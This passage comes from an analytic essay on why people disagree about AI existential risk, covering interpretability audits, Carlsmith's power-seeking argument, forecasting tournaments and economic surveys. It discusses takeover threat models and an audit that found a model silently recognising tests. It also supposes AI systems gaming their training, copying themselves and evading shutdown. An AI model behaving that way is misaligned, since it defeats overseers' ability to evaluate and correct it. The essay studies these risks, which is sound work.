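The alternative is to examine the model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a pattern of activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the rebuilt pattern is close to the original, the description must contain much of the original's information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

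A safety team would most want this kind of information, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model has recognised the test. But the training doesn't reward descriptions for being truthful, so the researchers had to check their findings by other methods. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

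Researchers disagree about how far such methods can go. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up on ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of practical problems, as Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, thinks many in the field became discouraged too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread an early, badly designed image model, in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. With ordinary improvements to the design, he can interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in even the largest models are now understandable. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to recognise a plan that involves millions of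 them.

*Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, gives a rough guess of 20% to 30% for the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and warns that many of them could fail together. If very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up, every method that works by adjusting the training fails at once. Two independent safeguards that each fail 20% of the time would both fail only 4% of the time, but if they share a weakness, both could fail as much as 20% of the time.

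The same uncertainty affects how people judge the companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic impressive if the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if they are much harder than that.

### Whether capability would bring decisive power

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and Carlsmith stressed that damage on this scale falls far short of disempowering everyone. A system trying to take power would need money, computers, human helpers or automated factories, and each attempt to get them could expose it. Chip plants cost billions of dollars and take a long time to build. A system that outperforms the best individual experts might still lose to large organisations with good technology, including other AI systems that remain on the human side.

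Narayanan and Kapoor build much of their case on the difference between capability and power. They define power as the ability to change the world, and argue that an AI gets it largely from the access and authority that people give it. Humans get their power mostly from technology, and AI can extend that power further, so a machine that beats an unaided person at some task hasn't necessarily overtaken people who use machines. They therefore want policy to focus on what AI systems are permitted to do.

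Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would find ways around any such limits. They can't say which ways, but don't regard this as a weakness in their argument. Someone playing the best chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. The comparison is helpful for contests where both sides start with equal resources and can see all the relevant facts. It is less convincing for the real world, where humans begin with the factories, armies and power stations, and where testing a new weapon may take months.

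Hinton has often said that there are very few examples of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, apart from a mother and her baby. Supporters of this view often point to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on human decisions. Carlsmith found that comparison suggestive but incomplete. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to shape human evolution, whereas people will design and train AI.

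He also rejected the assumption that one AI has to take over the world. Chimpanzees are powerless even though no single person rules the planet. If the most capable systems all sought power in unintended ways and ran most of the economy, he thought humanity's position would be precarious even if those systems competed with each other. This scenario challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's main safeguard, which is to restrict what AI may do. The safeguard works only while companies and governments are willing to apply it, and each of them may gain an advantage by granting AI a little more authority than its rivals do.

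Carlsmith assigned a probability of 95% to his last premise, that losing power permanently would be a catastrophe. Someone could reject this premise by believing that all highly intelligent minds come to share good values. He doubted that they do, because a program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it gets smarter. He thought that sharing power with AI might eventually be right if people chose to do so, and did not claim that humans should always stay in charge.

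### What multiplication can miss

Carlsmith's product is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he describes, because the catastrophe could happen without all six claims being true. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that doesn't quite qualify as APS might seek power. He thought these possibilities might add a percentage point or two. He left out other dangers, including people who use AI to seize power for themselves. A complete p(doom) would have to include those, so his 5% and the surveys' 5% are estimates of different things.

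Multiplying also goes wrong if people don't fully take into account that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is an even chance that making AI safe is easy or hard, and that catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 20% chance of going wrong if safety is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. Considered separately, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct probability of catastrophe is 26%, because each failure is evidence that safety is hard, which raises the probabilities for the three steps to 50%, 68% and 76%.

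Carlsmith's fifth premise requires a large adjustment of this kind. Readers must imagine a world where safe AI was hard to build, companies released unsafe systems anyway, and a trillion dollars of damage followed. Governments in that world have probably ignored several warnings. Someone who imagined the governments of an average future instead might give the premise 10% rather than 40%, which would reduce the final estimate to 1.3%.

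The number of steps can also affect the estimate. People hesitate to give any step a probability as high as 99%, so multiplying many steps together tends to produce a low number whatever the argument is about. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares suspected that it had made even his own 77% too low. Carlsmith's three-step version gave almost the same result as his six-step one, which is some reassurance, but he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in six steps. He also noted the opposite danger: with few steps, it can be easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong.

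The forecaster Eli Lifland objects to Carlsmith's choice of which probabilities to multiply. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he argues that the report should ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid catastrophe. Suppose that reaching such a state requires six achievements, including a technical solution, its adoption by every leading company and an international agreement. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of reaching safety is only 26%. Each uncertain step lowers the probability of the chain's final outcome, which is catastrophe in Carlsmith's report and would be safety in Lifland's version.

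Carlsmith also reworded his premises in positive terms and again got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This doesn't answer Lifland's objection, because Carlsmith only negated each premise, so any one of the negated premises being true was still enough to avoid catastrophe. Which version is better is a factual question. Carlsmith's chain is more natural if catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together, and Lifland's is more natural if avoiding catastrophe requires people to do several difficult things.

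A single detailed story can cause the opposite error. Each added detail makes a story less probable, since more has to be true, but often makes it more believable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in the 1980s with two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and then break off relations with the United States, and the other estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability. The AI Futures Project's earlier *AI 2027* tells the story of an AI disaster almost month by month, and its readers included Vice President JD Vance. Such a story is useful for showing that a sequence of events is coherent, but how convincing it feels is a poor guide to its probability. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which struck him as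 "a very specific way things could go".

### Proof of danger or proof of safety

Much of the evidence at each step is thin, so people's estimates depend heavily on what they believed before they looked at it. Suppose a new finding is three times as likely if advanced AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Someone who started at 1% should move to about 3%, and someone who started at 90% should move to about 96%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they are still 93 points apart. Four independent findings of that strength would move the first person from 1% to 45%.

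The starting points come from different comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with earlier technologies such as electricity, which changed society enormously but left people in control, so they treat extinction as an extraordinary claim that requires strong evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the arrival of a more intelligent species, so they ask for strong evidence that humans would be all right. Data about current models cannot settle which comparison is better, because the dispute is about whether future systems will resemble them.

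Some researchers are sceptical more generally of long abstract arguments about unprecedented events, however plausible each step sounds, and want observations before they assign any serious probability. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), Rose Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals and strong theoretical arguments that they might seek power, but no public example of a misaligned system doing so. Readers could be worried or unconvinced by these findings, depending on whether they trust theory or wait for observations.

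People can use one default when judging what is likely and another when deciding what to do. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2001 with a toll bridge. A cautious planner estimating revenue assumes half as many drivers as expected, but a cautious engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy lorries. Someone can therefore think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still demand that companies prove their systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring such proof for AI, partly because they think nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe well enough to base restrictions on it. They prefer measures that make society more resilient whichever view is right. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

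People who accept the same findings also disagree because some want proof of danger before restricting a model, while others want proof of safety before releasing one. In METR's review of Anthropic's July models, for example, the first group can cite the reviewers' best guess that the risk was low, and the second can cite the reviewers' doubts.

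## Measuring which beliefs drive the disagreement

Carlsmith and Soares gave probabilities for the same steps, so it is easy to see where they disagree. Few other people have done this, so in 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought sceptics and concerned people together and asked which future events would change their minds. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked several groups about the US economy, then calculated how much of the spread in the answers came from beliefs about the pace of AI progress and how much from beliefs about its effects.

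*Why They Disagree* looks for the sources of disagreement in discussions on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorting each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The forecasting studies gave everyone the same definitions, so they mainly measure factual and causal beliefs.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Ideally they agree beforehand on what evidence should change each side's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023, partly because critics of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought its participants had barely engaged with each other.

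The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, the team looked for people likely to put existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because the team recruited from opposite ends of the range, the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence about expert opinion in general, and the study can only help explain why such a gap exists.

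The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had extra reading about the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and find events that would change their estimates. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group would have.

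| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The arguments probably caused only part of this small shift. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, the median rose slightly while the mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the group did not clearly move in either direction.

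Such stubbornness is common among scholars too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in these projects whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some had at least learned from joint studies the conditions under which each side's theory held, but researchers can't yet run a joint study to test forecasts about 2100.

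One possible explanation for the gap is that the sceptics expected a few people to survive almost any disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics considered this more likely than an existential catastrophe, but the groups were still far apart.

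### How much a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's estimate. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the team turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did.

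The team could then work out each person's estimate for the case where the event did not happen, because a consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by likelihood.

Suppose the event is that, by 2030, an AI system copies itself onto outside computers and evades its developers for a month. A concerned forecaster and a sceptic might respond as follows.

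| | Now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 20% | 35% | 10% |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Difference in percentage points | 19.9 | 34.7 | 9.95 |
| Concerned estimate divided by sceptical estimate | 200 | 117 | 200 |

To be consistent, the concerned forecaster must give the event a 40% chance of happening, and the sceptic must give it 20%. If it happens, both become more worried, and the gap between their estimates grows by almost 15 percentage points. But the sceptic's estimate triples while the concerned forecaster's less than doubles, so the two estimates are closer when compared by ratio. Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms, which measure ratios, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

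Each forecaster expects the other's estimate to change on average, but not their own. If the sceptic's 20% chance is correct, the concerned forecaster's estimate should fall from 20% to an average of 15%. If the concerned forecaster's 40% chance is correct, the sceptic's estimate should rise from 0.1% to an average of 0.15%. Both can therefore sincerely welcome new evidence while expecting it to support their own view.

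The study scores a crux by its value of information, which is how much the answer should reduce a person's uncertainty on average. The worked examples in the study match the standard formula from information theory. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

and the value of a crux is *H* for the person's present estimate minus the average *H* of the two estimates they might move to. Dividing this by the present *H* compares the crux with a perfect crystal ball, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen and so would score 100%.

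The invented crux scores about 9% for the concerned forecaster and 5% for the sceptic. Among real questions with a 2030 deadline, the best for the concerned group had a median score of 2.4%, and the best for the sceptics had a median of 1.2%. People differed in which questions they found informative, so the medians were higher when the team used each person's own best question, at 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

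### What would change their minds

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the cruxes. The risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
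| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction through AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

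The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The researchers think this is most likely because those people would change their minds only if something surprising had happened. But this kind of crux doesn't identify the evidence that would matter. If superforecasters are waiting for other superforecasters to become worried, something else has to persuade the first ones.

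The other strong cruxes differed between the groups. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment. A theoretical solution to alignment would have removed nearly all their worry but would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics wanted to know whether technologies capable of killing everyone were coming and whether AI systems would seek power in the real world, for example by swinging an election. More research on one group's main doubts would therefore do little to persuade the other.

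It mattered to both groups whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely but would have raised their risk estimates tenfold if there was one. The concerned group would have been somewhat reassured if nobody had found such abilities by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

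These figures are fragile because each group had only 11 people. Participants answered almost the same question about AI abilities twice, first in ten minutes and later in about an hour. Between the two versions, the concerned group's median probability of a positive finding fell from 40% to 25%. The risk that sceptics would assign after such a finding rose from 0.25% to 1%.

Some popular topics made no difference to the median person in each group, who would have kept the same estimate if the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year to 2030, if AI systems wrote published academic reviews and hit apps, or if the US government required tests before deployment. Many participants saw little connection between 4% growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

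The concerned group gave a 43% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. This question scored 8.9% for the median concerned participant, the highest of any question, although its later deadline gave it an advantage. Participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. One concerned participant would become less worried, because humanity would have lived through a year with extremely powerful AI.

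Mathematics also limits how much the sceptics could expect to learn. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Nobody asked participants how they would react to several alarming events together, so the scores of separate questions can't be added up. The study shows that no single question it included would settle much by 2030, but a run of alarming events might.

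### Similar fears on different dates

The groups agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Both groups therefore accepted something close to Carlsmith's first premise.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about what would follow the development of powerful AI. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to have severe effects, or that many uncommon tasks would continue to require people. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute still lists the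 long delay that sceptics expect between powerful AI and AI dominance as a question for further research.

A reader of that summary objected that AI might also become the main force if people chose to follow AI advisers that served their interests, or handed control to carefully chosen successors. The dates therefore don't show when either group expects a disaster.

The groups were much closer on severe harm over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly. If the sceptics had spread theirs perfectly evenly, about 2.3 percentage points of their 30% would fall before 2100, which is still almost 20 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by that date. That gap would come from the wider range of outcomes, which included widespread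 misery that people survive. This rough calculation suggests that dates and severity both matter a great deal.

It also shows that "sceptic" is a misleading name for some members of the group. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Others expected AI to become very powerful eventually but thought 2100 was too soon for it to kill everyone. Sceptics like these could support many of the same precautions as someone with a p(doom) of 20%.

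### The pace of progress and its effects

The adversarial collaboration relied on participants to predict how they would change their minds. Karger and colleagues instead compared forecasts made under different assumptions. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took about eight hours on average. About one in forty of the 4,866 experts they contacted ended up in the final sample. They weighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location.

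Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI ability in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents then forecast economic growth, employment and other outcomes, overall and for each scenario.

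The table shows each group's median answers. The team grouped industry staff and policy researchers as "AI experts" in most of the analysis. The medians for the three scenarios don't have to add up to 100%.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Yearly growth around 2050 | Yearly growth around 2050 if progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.3% | 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
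| AI experts | 30% | 50% | 15% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 46% | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 30% | 45% | 19% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' median probabilities of slow progress are within about ten percentage points of each other. Among the economists, a quarter gave slow progress less than 17% and another quarter gave it more than 60%. As in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, it is hard to predict someone's forecast from their profession.

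To find the sources of this variation, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Let *Y* be the outcome, such as growth in 2030, let *R* be whether AI progress is rapid, and let *I* be a forecaster picked at random. With E for an average and V for a variance, which measures spread, the total variance splits into four parts:

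V[*Y*] = E[V(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + V(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*]).

The table lists the four parts in the same order, with their shares of the variance in economists' forecasts.

| Source of variance | GDP growth in 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| A forecaster's own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
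| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| A forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts is the largest part of both totals. Their disagreement with each other is overwhelmingly about what happens to the economy at a given level of AI progress. For growth in 2030, disagreement about these economic effects accounts for about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about the chance of rapid progress. The pattern was the same in the other groups.

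### Two forecasters compared

Two invented forecasters show what this kind of calculation does. Both expect growth of 2% a year unless AI progress is rapid. The cautious forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects it to bring 3.5% growth. The bold forecaster gives it a 40% chance and expects 8%. Their overall forecasts are

0.2 × 3.5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.3%, and

0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 2% = 4.4%.

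The two forecasts differ by 2.1 percentage points. If the cautious forecaster adopted only the bold forecaster's 40% chance, the forecast would rise by 0.3 points to 2.6%. Adopting only the 8% growth figure would raise it by 0.9 points to 3.2%. Together, these separate changes account for 1.2 points. The remaining 0.9 points are an interaction, which appears only when both beliefs change, because a large effect adds more to the forecast when it is also more likely.

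There is no single correct way to divide the interaction. If the bold forecaster cut the chance of rapid progress to 20%, their forecast would fall by 1.2 points, four times as much as the same belief contributed when starting from the other side. People who already expect AI to transform the economy therefore have good reason to think that the disagreement is largely about the pace of progress.

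The published formula has no separate interaction term. If both hypothetical forecasters were certain about growth within each scenario, the formula would attribute 87% of their disagreement to the effects of rapid progress and 13% to its probability. The probability component equals the variance in people's probabilities multiplied by the square of the difference in average growth between scenarios. This component was tiny in the survey partly because economists, on average, expected even rapid progress to change growth only modestly.

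### Cunningham's objection

The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote his summary: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He argued that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI abilities will improve, and less over how quickly businesses will adopt AI or how well its services can replace human ones. Two economists with the same theory of automation might make very different forecasts because one expects a better chatbot and the other expects machines that can do any job.

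Economists' written explanations in the survey support Karger and colleagues. The most common reason they gave for expecting modest growth was that organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. These obstacles could limit growth even if AI became extremely capable.

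The survey probably counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Two people who both imagine "rapid progress" may have different AI systems in mind, because the scenario combines research, programming, creative work and robotics. One may also expect AI to barely pass the threshold, while the other expects it to go far beyond. Karger and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think they had little effect, since respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

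The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030 and respondents had to imagine the next twenty years. If two economists assume rapid progress to 2030 but one expects it to stall afterwards, their different employment forecasts for 2050 count as disagreement about effects. This could be one reason the share of variance in labour force forecasts attributed to such disagreement rises from 11.6% for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050.

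About two-thirds of the within-scenario disagreement over growth in 2030 comes from the combined slow and moderate scenario, where economists may be disagreeing about population or trade rather than highly capable AI. The remaining third is still nearly twenty times as large as the disagreement due to economists assigning different probabilities to rapid progress. The result for 2030 therefore looks fairly solid for these economists. It is less secure for 2050 or for the industry leaders in Cunningham's debate, some of whom hold more extreme views than almost anyone in the sample.

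### From economic growth to extinction

A result about growth and employment may not hold for extinction, since both could look healthy shortly before people lost control of AI. Economists have decades of data on growth and employment, and they expect slow adoption to soften the effects of new technology. But slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would offer less protection against a system that escaped from its developer's computers. The survey also had no questions about whether AI systems would pursue unintended aims or whether people could keep control of them, which are central to most high estimates of extinction risk.

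The variance shares would also look different for an event that either happens or doesn't, where even a very large disagreement about risk can account for a small share of the variance. Suppose one person gives an existential catastrophe a 0.12% chance and another gives it 20%. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, but disagreement would account for only about 11% of the total variance. Nearly all the rest would come from the second person's uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen.

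The pace of AI progress may matter more for the risk of catastrophe than for economic growth. The median economist expected growth in 2030 to be 2.0% with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which used the same scenarios, the median expert thought rapid progress would raise the chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 from 2% to 10%.

Even this effect is too small to explain the widest disagreements. If everybody accepted those two figures and disagreed only about progress up to 2030, all their overall estimates would lie between 2% and 10%. In 2023, the sceptics gave a 1% chance of a much deadlier event, the death of more than 60% of humanity, while the concerned participants gave it 32%. To differ that much, people must disagree about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of ability, or about what happens to it after 2030.

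## Knowledge, selection, incentives and inside information

People who disagree about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of ability often differ in what they have read, where they work and which systems they have seen. These differences may explain part of the disagreement, but they can't show who is right. An employee whose company rewards a belief may still be correct, and so may a professor who has never read the arguments against their view. Knowing where a group's opinion comes from is more useful for judging whether its members reached it independently or picked it up from each other.

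### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Yampolskiy thinks many sceptics have never studied the risks they dismiss. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he argues that expertise in developing AI is not expertise in making it safe, and that many commentators seem unaware of the literature on the risks. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, so he is not a neutral judge, but researchers can test his claim about sceptics. In a 2025 survey, Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four terms from safety research and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

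The answers formed two clusters. People who agreed that future AI systems will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that people worry too much about catastrophic risks and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tended to agree that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

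These clusters group answers and don't split respondents into two separate camps. Across the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Only 21% of respondents said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence. People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so in a simple linear comparison familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

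The contrast was larger for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But that 15% is only about four people out of roughly 25.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. His correlations don't establish this, because people who are already worried may seek out that literature. People's preferences may also affect both what they read and what they believe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon were much more confident about the off switch than those who never wanted it built.

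People who join the safety community may also learn its vocabulary and conclusions together. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography of that community by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, who found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk that members would come to think alike.

A few safety researchers can produce such a correlation even if knowledge changes nobody's mind. Suppose a survey reaches ten safety researchers, who all know a concept and all reject the statement that the risks are overstated. It also reaches 100 other experts, of whom 20 know the concept. Among the others, half of those who know the concept agree with the statement, and so do half of those who don't know it. Then 10 of the 30 people who know the concept agree (33%), compared with 40 of the 80 who don't know it (50%). Field's sample had about ten safety researchers,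 and they disagreed with the statement far more strongly than anyone else.

Knowing a field's terms also isn't evidence that its claims are true. Homeopaths know the vocabulary of homeopathy better than chemists do. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew slightly less about the harder parts of machine learning, so a sceptic could just as easily argue that their concern comes from unfamiliarity with how AI works.

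Field also ran a small experiment that could have separated cause from correlation. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. He then asked for their views again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people reacted much the same way to all four texts. Only 87 people got this far, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. People also learn much less from a few minutes of reading than they would from studying the literature.

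The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration are a better test. After eight weeks they could list the concerned group's best arguments but remained unconvinced, which shows that people can know the arguments well and still reject them. However, most of these sceptics were superforecasters chosen for their low estimates, so they don't represent AI researchers who have never looked into the subject.

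### Researchers at companies and universities

Field's next study compared the views of researchers at different employers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss the automation of AI research. In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics, including five PhD students. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

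The participants agreed about a good deal. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems get better at programming and then gradually take over more of the research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. At least four of those 20 were academics, since only 16 participants came from outside academia.

They disagreed about how serious the remaining obstacles were. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path through steady improvement of existing methods. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. The former company researchers had mixed views, and most people elsewhere in industry and at non-profits also saw major obstacles.

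One professor argued that improving a model is essentially a huge search through design choices, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can reliably predict which ideas will be groundbreaking. The student added that most research ideas are mediocre, and that models tend to learn what is typical of their data rather than what is exceptional.

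A company researcher had a partial answer to this. Models had recently become able to evaluate and rank their own answers, and the researcher expected that once they did this well enough, human time would no longer limit progress. Even the doubtful student expected that within a year or two AI systems would find ways to make a model's initial training significantly more efficient. The two sides agreed more about what would happen soon than about whether it would lead to fully automated research.

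The study is too small to show how common these views are. Ten participants came through recommendations and professional contacts, and seven were chosen because they had published on self-improving AI or related subjects. Field alone devised the categories. An AI model, Claude, then read the transcripts and assigned each participant to a position such as "clear path" or "major obstacles". Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the five companies the study covers. Nobody measured how often a second human coder would agree with Field's coding.

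The interviews also provide little direct evidence about p(doom), because someone can see a clear path to automated research and expect the results to be safe, or see major obstacles and think that overcoming them would be disastrous.

### Four explanations for the divide

The participants' explanations for the divide included who chooses to join the companies, what the companies gain from bold claims, how universities treat such claims, and what insiders get to see. The table shows what should happen if each were the main cause.

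| Main cause | When a researcher joins a company | When they leave | When they answer anonymously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers join the companies | Their view stays the same | Their view stays the same, unless doubts made them leave | No change |
| Companies gain from bold claims | They become bolder | They become more cautious once they have nothing to gain | Company staff sound more cautious than in public |
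| Academic culture penalises bold claims | They speak more freely | They become quieter if they return to a university | Academics sound bolder than in public |
| Insiders see unreleased systems | Their view changes after they see the systems | Their view slowly goes out of date | No change |

Company participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the frontier companies. Carlsmith, for example, joined Anthropic more than three years after he put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Such selection can create a large divide without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new AI graduates see a clear path to automated research. If 30% of them join frontier companies, along with 5% of the other 800, 60% of the recruits will see a clear path, compared with 16% of the graduates who go elsewhere.

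Self-selection can also have very large effects on risk estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median audience member before an event at Harvard University put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment between 40% and 60%. The median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had said 5%. The wording differed and the surveys were more than two years apart, but people with little interest in the danger probably had little reason to attend. AI researchers are also a self-selected group, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

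Selection does not explain why the recruits believed in rapid progress before they were hired. If they had good reasons, the companies may have hired the people who understood the technology best.

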